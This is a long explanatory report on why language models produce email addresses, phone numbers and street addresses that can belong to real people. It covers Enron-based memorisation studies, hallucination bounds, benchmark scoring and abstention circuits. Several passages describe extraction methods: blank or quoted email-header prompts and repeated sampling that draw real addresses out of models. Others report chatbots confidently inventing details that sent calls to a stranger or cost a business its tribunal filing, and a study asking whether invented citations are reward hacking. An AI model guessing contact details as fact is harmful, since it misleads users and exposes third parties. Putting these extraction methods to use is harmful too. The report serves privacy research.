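# When language models guess contact details: why invented addresses are often real, and what that means for privacy

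## What it means for a language model to guess an address

Large language models sometimes include email addresses, phone numbers or postal addresses in the text they generate. Some of these come from a web page or document that a chatbot has just looked up. A model is guessing when it gives a contact detail without such a source and without reliable knowledge that the detail is right. Guesses raise a privacy question because an address that a model put together from common parts can belong to the person the user had in mind, or to a stranger.

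Suppose a user wants to write to Tilda Marrowick, who restores old maps for a small firm with a website at example.com, and asks a chatbot for her email address. The firm has never published one. The chatbot replies that it is tilda.marrowick@example.com. (Here example.com stands in for a real firm's domain. Internet standards reserve it for documentation, so mail sent there reaches nobody.) The reply has the right format and the same even tone as a correct answer, and it may be correct.

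### How the reply comes about

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the text so far to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Here the user's question has already supplied a name and a domain. Suppose that after "tilda" the model gives a dot a probability of 0.6, the surname without a dot 0.2, an @ sign 0.1, and everything else 0.1. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it writes the dot every time. Sampling picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so it writes the dot in about six replies out of ten and produces "tildamarrowick" or plain "tilda" in some of the others. With sampling, the same question can therefore produce different addresses each time it is asked.

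The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose the reply has begun with "tilda". If a dot comes next with probability 0.6, the surname follows the dot with probability 0.9, and the @ sign and domain follow that with probability 0.95, then the full address has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about one half. That number measures how well the string fits the text before it, and no step in the calculation checks whether Marrowick reads mail at that address. The model can also abstain by generating a sentence that says it does not have the address, but it chooses that sentence by probability too, just as it would an address.

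*Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (Huang, Shao and Chang, 2022) splits an email address at the @ sign into a local part and a domain. The domain is usually easy to guess, since a whole firm shares it and prints it on its website. The local part is harder, though people seldom choose it at random. More than half of the addresses in the collection studied followed an address pattern, a regular way of building an address from a name. The paper lists 28 patterns, ten of them for names in two parts. For Tilda Marrowick, those ten give tilda.marrowick, tilda_marrowick, tildamarrowick, tilda, marrowick, tmarrowick, tildam, mtilda, marrowickt and tm. Anyone who knows the domain can try these, with or without a language model, but they won't find an address like heron62@example.com, which isn't built from her name.

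A model has less to go on when it guesses a phone number. A North American number has ten digits: three for the area, three for the local exchange and four for the subscriber's line. The first six form a prefix that is tied to a place and recurs across many web pages, so a model can easily get it right. The last four can't be inferred from a person's name. But each prefix has only 10,000 possible endings, and where phone companies have assigned a good share of them, an arbitrary ending has a good chance of belonging to somebody. A made-up street address is also quite likely to be real, because the same street names recur from town to town and nearly every street has a number 12.

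### Memorisation and association

Huang and colleagues distinguish two abilities that bear on whether the model stored Marrowick's address or built it. A model has *memorised* a contact detail if prompting it with some sequence from its training data makes it produce that detail under greedy decoding. It can *associate* the detail with its owner if a prompt written by someone without access to the training data, usually one containing the owner's name, does the same. The difference matters because a person looking for an address generally has the owner's name but not the text that came before the address in a training document.

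A model can memorise an address without associating it with its owner's name. *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Shao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an email that closes "Have a great day", followed by a smiley, the name John Doe and his address. If the model continues the sign-off with the right address, it has memorised the address. If it also completes "The email address of John Doe is" correctly, it has associated the address with the name. Training on that email teaches the model to continue that particular text. The smiley and the line break help prompt the address, and a plain question contains neither. So a model may reproduce heron62@example.com after the exact sign-off of an old email from Marrowick and still answer a direct question about her with tilda.marrowick. Huang and colleagues recovered at best 8.8 per cent of addresses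 when they gave the model the preceding text, and little more than one per cent when they gave it a name without the domain.

Memorisation and association are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. Shao and colleagues concede that association probably depends on some memorisation. A bigger difficulty is that if Marrowick's address really is tilda.marrowick@example.com, the chatbot in the example passes the test for association even if it never saw the address in training and only followed a pattern.

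Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, built their study around this problem. They score each prompt by how much of the answer it gives away, dividing the length of the longest run of characters shared by the prompt and the target by the length of the target, after tidying the format. If the prompt contains Marrowick's name, the local part tilda.marrowick scores close to 1 and heron62 close to 0. They argue that only successes at low scores count as evidence of memory, and conclude that most of the leakage in earlier studies came from models completing cues in the prompt. They also add a category that Huang and colleagues did not have, *extractable* memorisation, in which a model produces a detail after a generic request for addresses that names nobody.

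Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, accept that a model may have produced the address by completing a pattern, but still count it as a leak because it exposes a real person's contact detail either way. Anyone who wants to know what a model has stored needs the stricter test of Luo and colleagues. The origin of the guess makes little difference to Marrowick, who gets the emails regardless, except that deleting her address from the training data would not stop a model from constructing it again from her name.

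### Where a guess can land

A guess can have four results, and they hurt different people.

A guessed address can reach the right person. This helps the user, and often the owner too if the owner is a plumber looking for work, but someone who has moved to get away from a former partner may not want to be found. Gizmodo (2026), discussing reports of chatbots giving out phone numbers, treats wrong numbers as a predictable nuisance and disclosing a person's real number as perhaps the greater worry for most people.

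The guess can be a wrong-person hit, a working address or number that belongs to someone other than the person or firm the user asked about. If the chatbot had answered tmarrowick and the firm had also employed a Theo Marrowick, Theo would have received Tilda's mail. A wrong phone number can reach someone with no connection to the question. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre*, reports on a man who kept getting complaints and queries from customers of cosmetic clinics and online pharmacies after Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT gave out his number by mistake. He received at least eight calls or messages between August and October. The person who bears most of the harm here never used the chatbot and has no obvious way to correct it. The callers can lose privacy too, since a customer with a question for a clinic may tell a stranger things meant for a doctor.

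The string can also be well-formed but unassigned, meaning that it follows the rules for an address but has no mailbox. The harm then falls on the user. Bureau of AI's *ChatGPT gave Inland Fireworks a wrong email address*, an entry in a register of AI incidents, reports that an Australian fireworks business asked ChatGPT how to apply to an industrial tribunal in New South Wales for a review of notices under which the state's safety regulator had seized fireworks worth $80,000. The business sent its application a day before the deadline, to an address that did not exist, and received no notice that delivery had failed. The tribunal refused to treat the application as valid or to allow more time. The business stands to lose the fireworks and to pay more than $100,000 for their destruction.

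An address may be unassigned only temporarily, since somebody could register an invented domain next month and receive any mail sent to it. Mail to an unassigned address can also reach a person now, because some firms route all misaddressed mail to a shared inbox that an employee reads.

The last possibility is a placeholder, an address or number that reaches nobody because the bodies that run the system have set it aside for examples or fiction. Addresses at example.com are placeholders, as are the North American numbers from 555-0100 to 555-0199. A placeholder wastes some of the user's time and harms nobody else, at least if the user notices before a deadline passes. Some addresses that resemble placeholders do reach people. An address that looks made up may well have an owner if its domain is outside the reserved set. Luo and colleagues also found generic local parts such as info@ and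 service@ when they asked models for addresses without naming anyone, and these often lead to a firm's reception desk.

Nobody can tell these results apart by reading the reply, and sorting them afterwards is hard even for researchers. Makhlouf and colleagues gave 5,000 prompts at a time to GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small model that anyone can download. On average, it generated 1,632 different strings per run in the format of an email address. Only 27 of them were verified, meaning that the researchers found them in an archive of company email in the model's training data. Some of the other 1,605 or so may belong to people whose addresses appear elsewhere in the training data, or to people who appear nowhere in it, which is why the researchers call their verified counts a lower bound.

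### From the weights, the web or the prompt

Many chatbots can look up an address instead of guessing it. In this process, called retrieval, the system searches the web or a store of documents and gives the model the passages closest to the question to use in its answer. An address copied from one of these passages can still be wrong if the page is out of date or the model attaches one firm's number to another firm's name. But the user can check the address against the page, and its owner can remove the source by getting the page taken down. When a model guesses an address from its weights (the numbers that training sets inside the model), there is no source page to check or take down.

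When a chatbot doesn't cite a source, it is hard to tell whether a phone number came from its training data or from a search. Gizmodo calls the training-data explanation an assumption. That caution is sensible for most individual complaints, since a stranger's number might just as well have come from a mangled search result.

A model can also guess an address from clues in the prompt. Suppose the user had mentioned that Marrowick's colleagues write from a.lund@example.com and b.frost@example.com. The obvious guess is t.marrowick@example.com, and a careful human reader would make it too. Makhlouf and colleagues distinguish memorisation from inference, which means deriving something personal from the context the model has been given. In their example, a few remarks about traffic, the price of tea and snacks, and a sports ceremony in 2010 are enough for a reader to work out that the writer probably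 lives in Qatar and is about 30. An inferred address is still a guess, since nothing in the prompt states it, but most of the information came from the user, so it would be a mistake to blame the training data. The guess in the original Marrowick exchange was also partly inferred, because the user had typed in the name and the domain.

### Who is asking

The attacker in the study by Makhlouf and colleagues sends thousands of ordinary prompts, reads only the replies, and knows the format of an email address but no particular addresses. Someone collecting addresses in bulk can tolerate a low success rate, because wrong guesses waste almost no effort and even a few dozen live addresses out of 1,600 are a gain.

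An attacker targeting a named person needs that person's correct address, which is much harder to get from a model that is bad at linking names to addresses. Huang and colleagues judged this risk low for the models they tested. Chatbots that can search the web may change that assessment. *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026), from the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab, mentions ongoing work by Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva on how people can use chatbots to find personal information about individuals.

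Ordinary users, by contrast, ask once and act on the answer. They may not even have asked for an address. The fireworks business wanted to know how to lodge an application, and the model included an address in the instructions. The same errors that frustrate a stalker therefore harm the customer of a clinic and the stranger who picks up the phone, so a single accuracy figure for a model can't establish whether its guesses are safe.

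### The Enron corpus and the Pile

Much of the research on these questions uses the Enron corpus, a collection of more than 600,000 emails from 158 employees of Enron, the American energy firm that collapsed in December 2001. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission gathered the emails from the company's servers during its investigation, and a computer scientist later bought a copy and released it to researchers. The corpus is also part of the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its models, trained several of them on the Pile, including the GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX models used in these studies.

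To find out whether a model has reproduced a real address, a researcher needs a model open to inspection, a complete copy of its training data, and real contact details somewhere in that data. This combination is rare. According to Makhlouf and colleagues, Enron is the only public corpus that is part of a known training set and contains many such details. They limited their reference list to the 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers that appear in both the original corpus and the version in the Pile, because processing had removed some details. Huang and colleagues also give an ethical reason for using the Enron emails. The emails were already public, so studying them exposes nobody further, whereas gathering new phone numbers and home addresses would. They add that a program can easily extract email addresses from running text. Of the four studies above, three also test phone numbers,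 and none tests home addresses.

Enron gave its staff addresses made of first name, dot and surname, which a model can complete without having memorized them, so Huang and colleagues excluded every address at the company's domain. After further filtering, they had 3,238 pairs of names and outside addresses. These addresses appear a median of six times and a mean of 26 times in the corpus, because replies to business emails quote earlier messages and signatures are repeated. The sample therefore doesn't represent well people whose address appears only once, such as on a choir's web page.

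## Why guesses follow the training data: the theory

A language model writes an email address one token at a time, but a guess is easier to analyse as two choices, a domain and a local part:

P(address | context) = P(domain | context) × P(local part | domain, context)

The vertical bar means "given", and the context is all the text so far. The model writes the local part before the domain, but the formula still holds because the probability of two things occurring together doesn't depend on which is counted first.

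Suppose a user has told the chatbot only that Tilda Marrowick restores old maps. Let example.com again stand in for her firm's domain, and example.net for that of a large free mail provider. The model might give the firm's domain a probability of 0.3, the provider's 0.6 and all others 0.1. If tilda.marrowick has a probability of 0.5 at the firm, the full address has a probability of 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15. People more often run their names together at the provider, so tildamarrowick might have a probability of 0.3 there. That makes the provider address slightly more likely, at 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.18. If the user then mentions the firm's website, the probability of the firm's domain might rise to 0.98, and that of tilda.marrowick@example.com to 0.98 × 0.5, or 0.49. The address is now more than three times as likely as before, although the user added nothing about Marrowick's email. Huang and colleagues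 saw this effect in their tests, where supplying the domain produced far more correct guesses than any rewording of the question did.

### Completion and recall

A local part can come from an address pattern or from a stored string. One way to picture this is as a weighted average of two sets of probabilities:

P(local part | domain, context) = w × R(local part) + (1 − w) × C(local part)

R stands for recall and favours strings that followed similar text in training. C stands for completion and favours addresses formed by applying common patterns to the name. The weight w runs from 0 to 1. This is only an explanatory model, since a real network has no separate setting for w and the network's weights hold both strings and patterns together.

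Suppose Marrowick's real address is heron62@example.com. Recall gives heron62 a probability of 0.9, while completion gives tilda.marrowick 0.5 and heron62 almost no probability. If her name and address appeared together once in the training data, w might be 0.02, which gives heron62 a probability of 0.018 and tilda.marrowick 0.49. If they appeared together dozens of times and w rose to 0.6, heron62 would have 0.54 and tilda.marrowick 0.2. The two are equally likely when w is about 0.36. As w rises, sampling produces the real address gradually more often, whereas greedy decoding produces the wrong address until w passes 0.36 and the real one after that.

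Huang and colleagues measured something close to this shift. The addresses that the largest model reproduced after seeing the text that preceded them appeared a median of about 30 times in the Enron corpus, compared with six for the whole test set. When the prompt supplied the domain, the addresses it got right had a median of only seven to nine appearances. This fits the mixture, because a model that has the domain can often complete the address from a pattern, which makes a rare address nearly as easy to guess as a common one. The comparison doesn't prove that repetition was the cause, since people who appear often in an archive may also have plainer addresses.

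The wording of the prompt also affects how much a model relies on recall. Two prompts in that study were identical except that one began with the header line that mail programs put above a quoted message. The largest model got none of 3,238 addresses right without the header and 40 right with it. The researchers then tried the prompt with the header on 3,238 addresses that were absent from the training data, and accuracy fell from 1.24 per cent to 0.19 per cent. So most of the 40 correct answers seem to have depended on recall. But 36 of them followed ordinary address patterns, which suggests that in many cases the model recalled only the domain.

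### Facts that appear once

A model with no strong pattern or memory to draw on could decline to answer. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a statistical reason why a model that has only been pretrained to predict text will often produce a falsehood instead.

Suppose that 30 per cent of the phone numbers in the training data appear exactly once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, this is roughly the chance that the next number from the same source will be new. A model that predicts its source well must therefore assign about 30 per cent of its probability to numbers that weren't in its training data. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all of the 30 per cent goes to errors.

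The theorem makes this exact. With a probability of at least 99 per cent over the choice of training data,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. A model is calibrated if the things it generates with a given probability turn up about that often in real text, and miscalibration measures how far it departs from this. The result assumes that the documents are independent samples from a world that doesn't change, and that each contains at most one fact and no falsehoods. It also assumes that falsehoods greatly outnumber facts. The condition that matters most for contact details is regularity: after training, no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than any other.

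Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". Their argument uses the language model itself to check answers. Let E be the number of possible errors. The checker accepts a string if the model would generate it with a probability above 1/E. Its test consists half of valid strings and half of random errors, so each error has a weight of 1/(2E). The model therefore generates any error that the checker wrongly accepts with more than twice the probability that the error has in the test. Together with a similar step for valid strings that the checker wrongly rejects, this shows that a calibrated model's error rate is at least about twice the checker's. A model that can't tell heron62 from heron63 when checking Marrowick's address will also get the address wrong when writing it.

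For facts without any pattern, the extended bound is

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, N is the number of examples and δ is a measure of miscalibration. If 100 million examples each pair a person with the last four digits of a phone number, every question has 9,999 wrong answers. The second term is then 0.0002 and the third about 0.015. If s is 0.30, a perfectly calibrated model would err at least 28 per cent of the time on questions like those in its training data.

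This theorem applies well to phone endings, because nothing about a person predicts them, but poorly to email addresses, which can follow a pattern. Kalai and Vempala's running example of an arbitrary fact is what somebody ate for lunch, when and where. They note that a model might hallucinate less about people with predictable eating habits, because it could learn the habit. Similarly, a model could learn that a firm gives every employee a first.last address. The theory therefore predicts many errors for endings like heron62 but makes no such prediction for tilda.marrowick, which a model can get right even if it never appeared in the training data.

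The theorem also doesn't cover every chatbot. A program that answers from a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" never makes an error, but it is badly calibrated. Post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can move a model in that direction. Before post-training, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well, but the match was worse afterward.

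Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran the first experiments on the bound. They used facts about films to train very simple models that predict each item from the one before it, and varied how often facts repeated. As the share of facts seen once rose from zero to 100 per cent, the share of generated statements that were false rose from about zero to about 50 per cent. This is compatible with the theorem, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, and these models became less calibrated as facts seen once became more common.

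They then fine-tuned four small language models on 10,000 invented biographies. Again, more repetition went with fewer false statements. Next they spoiled the calibration by repeating a small part of the training data several times. In one model, T5-Small, repeating 5 per cent of the examples ten times at the end of training cut false statements by about 40 per cent. In the two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, late repetition increased false statements, and early repetition cut them by only 8 to 10 per cent. The remedy is also awkward for contact details. Miao and Kearns warn that a model may start producing the repeated facts unprompted, and Huang and colleagues recommend removing duplicates from training data so that models store fewer addresses.

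### Scoring that rewards a guess

Even if post-training can teach abstention, chatbots still guess. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday three times. It gave three different wrong dates, even though the prompt requested an answer only if the model knew it. They blame the way developers score models. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If tilda.marrowick@example.com has a 49 per cent chance of being right, giving it scores 0.49 points on average, while abstaining scores none. Even a phone number with a one-in-10,000 chance of being right scores more on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

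They propose stating a penalty in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.5 a mistake loses one point, so guessing the address earns 0.49 − 0.51, or −0.02, on average, and abstaining is slightly better. At t = 0.9 a mistake loses nine points, and the same guess earns about −4.1. An address for a tribunal filing seems to call for a threshold near 0.9, and a shop's general enquiries address for a much lower one.

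Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the argument on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 factual questions. They had each model answer twice, compare its two answers and abstain if the answers disagreed. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from 44 per cent to 14 per cent. It also cut correct answers from 49 per cent to 42 per cent, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject a change that removed two thirds of the errors. When the prompt stated the scoring rules, the same method improved the scores of all four models. With penalties of three or nine points for a wrong answer, all four scored below zero without the method and would have done better to abstain every time.

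Comparing two answers would probably expose guessed phone numbers more reliably than guessed email addresses. Independent guesses at four arbitrary digits will seldom agree, but guesses at Marrowick's email address often will because they follow the same pattern. Their agreement is therefore no evidence that she uses that address.

The experiment establishes that accuracy scores penalise abstention, but it is harder to tell whether those scores caused today's models to guess. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) accepts the argument but limits it to cases where guessing is likely to improve the score. A blind guess always has a fair chance in a multiple-choice test, but in an open question guessing helps only if the model has some signal about the answer. Questions about contact details are open. An address pattern gives the model a strong signal about an email address, but it has almost no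 signal about the last digits of a phone number, so scoring explains invented email addresses better than it explains invented phone numbers.

The closest thing to a direct test is a study of citations, which, like contact details, have a strict format and are seldom checked by graders. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) registered predictions in advance and put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to open models at several stages of training. Invented citations rose from 4.8 per cent before post-training to 56.7 per cent after it. Asking for citations sharply raised the rate of invention in the post-trained models, but not in most of the models that had only been pretrained. A request for a contact number may well have the same effect. But the rise was not steepest where the incentive to invent a citation was strongest, as Naboulsi had predicted it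 would be. The study concludes that the results could be explained by models following the user's request, and that a proper test of reward hacking would have to change the reward during training.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment of that kind, which varied the size of the reward models received during training for saying "I don't know". A moderate reward cut wrong answers considerably with little loss in performance, particularly in larger models. So the reward controls how much a model guesses, at least on questions with checkable answers such as mathematics problems. This makes Kalai and colleagues' explanation more plausible, but it doesn't show that the scoring of existing benchmarks caused commercial chatbots to guess.

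### How recognising a name can suppress abstention

The incentive argument treats the model as a black box. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found a circuit inside the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model that produces "I don't know" by default. When the model recognises the name in a question, features that respond to known people and things switch this circuit off, and the model answers. The researchers suggested that many hallucinations occur when a name is familiar enough to switch off the circuit but the model doesn't know the requested fact. Ferrando and three co-authors (2024) had already found directions in another model's internal activity that indicate whether it recognises a name. By adding the signal for an unrecognised name, they made the model decline questions about people and things it did know.

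On this account, a model is most likely to guess the contact details of people whose names appear often in the training data but whose contact details don't, such as a well-known novelist with an unlisted phone number. Hardly anybody has written about Marrowick, so a model asked for Marrowick's details should answer "I don't know".

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) complicates this. The researchers tested ten open models on questions that have no definite answer or that lack the information needed. Just before each model wrote its first token, they compared its score for the best token that would begin an answer with its score for the best token that would begin an abstention. The difference correctly predicted whether the model would go on to answer in 97.6 per cent of cases. They traced this difference to parts of the network that favour answering, which act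 in the earlier layers, and parts that favour abstaining, which act later and are often too weak to reverse the result. On average, the answer token still scored higher for 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions.

In Anthropic's account, a model abstains by default unless it recognizes the subject, whereas in Nguyen and colleagues' account, the push to answer builds up first and abstention is a late correction. Both could be true, since the models differ and a question with a missing document tests something different from a question about an unknown person. But the second account makes it easier to see how a chatbot can invent an address for somebody as obscure as Marrowick. The information that would justify abstaining often exists inside the model. A small classifier that read the relevant parts of the network was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the models themselves at choosing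 between answering and abstaining.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports an internal signal that perfectly separated invented names from real ones but made words of refusal less likely. When the model was asked for the capital of Norlandia, a country that doesn't exist, its activity at a late layer pointed with about 99 per cent probability to the fragment "Nor", meaning it was about to copy the name back. If models treat unknown people's names the same way, this would make them more likely to guess addresses, because an address like tilda.marrowick is mostly a copy of the name.

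The known-name account holds only in a weaker form: familiarity affects whether a model answers, but it doesn't reliably prevent guesses. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that manipulating the familiarity signal can stop a model from abstaining as easily as it can make it abstain. The paper also notes that a system that abstains whenever a name is unfamiliar would abstain more often about obscure people and things. Such a system would protect Marrowick from guesses more than it would protect the novelist.

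### Why an invented detail can be real

Kalai and Vempala define an error as a false statement, such as "Marrowick's number ends in 4821". A number wrongly attributed to Marrowick can still belong to someone else. How often this happens depends on what share of possible contact details is in use.

Take a block of 10,000 phone numbers that share a prefix, and let r be the share that phone companies have assigned. One number picked at random from the block reaches somebody with probability r. The chance that n different numbers all miss is about (1 − r)^n, so the chance that at least one of them reaches somebody is

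1 − (1 − r)^n

If r is 0.4, one number has a 40 per cent chance of reaching somebody. With five numbers, the chance that at least one reaches somebody is 1 − 0.6^5, or 92 per cent, and with ten it is over 99 per cent. The formula is slightly off because the numbers are all different, but the error is negligible in a block of 10,000. Companies may also assign numbers in runs, which would cause a larger error because neighbouring guesses would tend to hit or miss together.

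The chance of reaching the right person is much lower. Even with the correct prefix, only one of the 10,000 possible endings belongs to Marrowick, while about 4,000 belong to other people. Unless the model recalls the number, a guessed phone number is therefore thousands of times more likely to reach the wrong person than the right one.

A small firm's email addresses use only a few of the local parts that people could invent, so tilda.marrowick@example.com probably reaches Marrowick or nobody. At a large mail provider, the result depends on how common the name is. Nobody else may be called Tilda Marrowick, and the obvious address may be free. But if 2,000 customers share a first name and surname, one of them almost certainly holds the plain first.last address, so a guess will nearly always reach somebody. If each of them is equally likely to have registered first, the chance that the guess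 reaches the person the user meant is one in 2,000. The others have had to add digits or initials that can't be worked out from a pattern.

Street addresses have more parts than phone numbers, and the parts have to fit together. If the model picks a common street name, there might be a 0.3 probability that the town has a street with that name and a 0.8 probability that the street has a house with the chosen number, which gives a 0.24 probability that the house exists. A wrong postcode may not protect the household, since a carrier or visitor can often find the house without it. A guessed address may be less likely to be real than a guessed phone number, but it can lead someone to go to the house in person.

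### Favoured digits

The calculation for phone numbers assumed that every ending is equally likely, but there is no reason to expect a language model to spread its probability evenly. It learns digits as it learns words, from how often they appear and in what context, and the numbers that appear in text are a skewed sample. Businesses publish their numbers more than private people do, and they prefer endings that customers can remember. Sequences like 1234 are common in examples and forms. Many models also treat several digits as one token, so they can produce a common group of digits in a single step.

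The best measurements of how strongly a model can favour some tokens over others come from text with few digits. In *PrivacyGuard*, Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025) gave Pythia-12B, an open model trained on the Pile, the first 50 tokens of each of 10,000 emails from the Enron corpus. They sampled each next token from only the 40 most probable. If the model had chosen evenly among those 40, the chance of reproducing the next 50 tokens exactly would have been about one in 10^80. The chance was above one in 100 for 6.8 per cent of the emails, and above one half for 1.4 per cent. A model that can favour one sequence of 50 tokens this strongly can do the same for a ten-digit number that its training data repeated.

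Direct evidence on digits is weaker. One of DeepSeek-V3's three wrong birthdays was 1 January, a date that people often enter as a default, but three attempts can't establish a preference. None of these studies counted how often each ending appeared in generated phone numbers.

An uneven distribution changes who gets the calls. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 users ask about different clinics in the same city, and each calls an invented number with the same prefix. Of all the possible numbers with that prefix, 40 per cent are in service. If the endings were random, about 380 people would get a call, and nearly all of them would get only one. If the model gave a single ending a probability of 0.05, about 50 users would receive the same number, and if that number were in service, one person would get all 50 calls. This could explain why one man got calls meant for several unrelated clinics and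 pharmacies, though a search error would have the same effect.

### What repeated attempts can extract

Repeated questions also bring out strings that a model rarely produces. If a string has probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it fails to appear in n attempts with probability (1 − p)^n. It therefore appears at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

This has the same form as the formula for phone blocks, but here the question stays the same and the answers can repeat. Researchers call this approach probabilistic extraction. Melis and colleagues call a target (n, p)-extractable if n attempts produce it at least once with probability p or more. Here p is the overall chance of success, no longer the chance per attempt. A tester doesn't need to run the attempts, because a single pass through the model gives the probability of every token in the target, and multiplying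 these gives the chance per attempt.

In the mixture example, heron62 had a probability of 0.018 when the training data contained Marrowick's address once. A user who asks once and gets the most probable answer will not see it. If the model samples its answers instead, heron62 has a 17 per cent chance of appearing at least once in ten attempts and an 84 per cent chance in 100. A 90 per cent chance takes 127 attempts.

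A single greedy answer can therefore make a model look safer than it is. In the Enron test, greedy decoding reproduced 4.5 per cent of the 50-token continuations exactly, but 6.8 per cent had a chance above one in 100 of appearing on each attempt. Each of those would have at least a 90 per cent chance of appearing within 230 attempts. Sampling from only the 40 most probable tokens at each step can never produce an address that includes a token outside those 40. The test also supplied the opening of each email, and someone who has only a name will usually have a smaller chance per attempt.

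A user may also not recognise the right address when the model produces it. In 127 attempts at Marrowick's address, the correct heron62 would appear about twice and tilda.marrowick about 62 times. A user who trusted the most frequent answer would write to the wrong address.

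## Tests on open models whose training data can be searched

Most of the evidence on whether models recall addresses, complete patterns or make addresses up comes from a few open models with searchable training data, mainly those that EleutherAI trained on the Pile. These models have had no post-training, so they continue whatever text the tester supplies rather than answering or refusing questions as a chatbot would.

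### Names, addresses and a simple rule

In 2022, Huang and colleagues set the pattern for later tests. They used their 3,238 names, all with addresses outside Enron's domain, to test three sizes of GPT-Neo. The models had 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). After each prompt, the model generated 100 tokens using greedy decoding. A program took the first email address in those tokens as the model's answer and marked it right only if it matched the recorded address exactly.

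Some prompts consisted of the text that came just before the address in the training data. The largest model got 5.47 per cent of the addresses right when given 50 tokens of this text, 7.60 per cent with 100 tokens, and 8.80 per cent with 200. The smallest model never got above 1.11 per cent. Of the 285 addresses that the largest model reproduced from 200 tokens, 42 did not fit any of the 28 address patterns in the paper, and it is hard to see how the model could have produced those without storing them.

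The models rarely produced the right address from a name alone. When the prompt was a name followed by a label for the email address, the largest model wrote an address for 3,230 of the 3,238 people and got one right. The best prompt of this kind imitated the header of a quoted message and got 40 right, or 1.24 per cent. Beam search, a decoding method that tracks several candidate strings and picks the most probable, raised that to 47. The researchers thought of the header prompt after noticing the header in the training data. They concede that this strictly breaks their definition of association, which assumes somebody who hasn't seen the data, though anybody who has replied to an email has seen such a header.

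In the control with addresses absent from the training data, the same prompt got 0.19 per cent right, or about six people. The model had to guess both the domain and the local part for each of them. The addresses behind the 40 had appeared in the training data a median of 20.5 times. The two groups may also differ in other ways, which weakens the control. People whose addresses are missing from the data may also work at firms whose domains are rare in it, and a rare domain is harder to guess whether or not the model remembers the person.

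Accuracy rose steeply when the prompt included the domain. For these prompts, the researchers added a comparison that many later studies lack, a rule baseline that uses no language model. Given only a name and a domain, this short program joins the first initial to the surname, so Tilda Marrowick becomes tmarrowick. Given other people's addresses at the same domain, it identifies the pattern each one follows and applies the most common pattern that fits the new name.

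| The prompt gives the domain and | GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters | Rule baseline |
|---|---|---|
| no examples | 11.77% | 15.75% |
| one example | 30.54% | 42.90% |
| two examples | 35.73% | 45.46% |
| five examples | 37.06% | 46.85% |

The rule beat the models in every comparison except one, in which neither had any examples and the middle-sized model did better by less than a percentage point. All but 17 of the largest model's 1,200 correct answers in the last row followed a standard pattern. Without examples, the model wrote the right local part for 571 people but the right full address for only 381. For the other 190, it got the domain wrong even though the domain was in the prompt, a mistake a program wouldn't make.

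Huang and colleagues conclude that an attacker who knows the domain gains nothing from the model. That seems right for an attacker, but it is less reassuring for everybody else, because a language model applies common address patterns without being asked, even for ordinary users who wouldn't run a program to guess an address before writing to somebody.

The accuracy score also does not show when a wrong guess is someone else's real address, which is the case that matters most for this report. If the model is asked for another person's address and writes tmarrowick, which belongs to Theo Marrowick, the guess is scored as an error, just like an address nobody owns. Given the domain and five examples, the largest model gave a wrong address for 2,037 people. Presumably, nearly all of these addresses had the right domain and followed common patterns, which makes them especially likely to belong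 to colleagues with similar names. Searching the archive for the wrong addresses would have given a minimum count of those that belonged to someone else, but the paper reports no such count.

### Address-shaped strings and verified addresses

Makhlouf and colleagues do look up what the models write, though their prompts aren't about any particular person. They tested seven models trained on the Pile, from 70 million to 6 billion parameters, with three kinds of prompt. They ran each combination three times with 5,000 prompts per run, for a total of 63 runs and 315,000 outputs. At each step the models sampled from the 40 most probable tokens. For each run, the researchers counted the distinct strings formatted as email addresses and how many of them they could verify against the reference list from the Enron emails.

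The simplest prompt was a blank email header, with empty sender, recipient and subject lines. Given 5,000 of these, GPT-J-6B, the largest of the seven models, wrote an average of 4,963 different strings that looked like addresses, of which 374 were verified. Prompts using the opening words of real training emails produced slightly more verified addresses, 413, while ready-made sentences inviting the model to supply an address produced 114. The researchers think the blank header works because it resembles the start of the emails in the training data.

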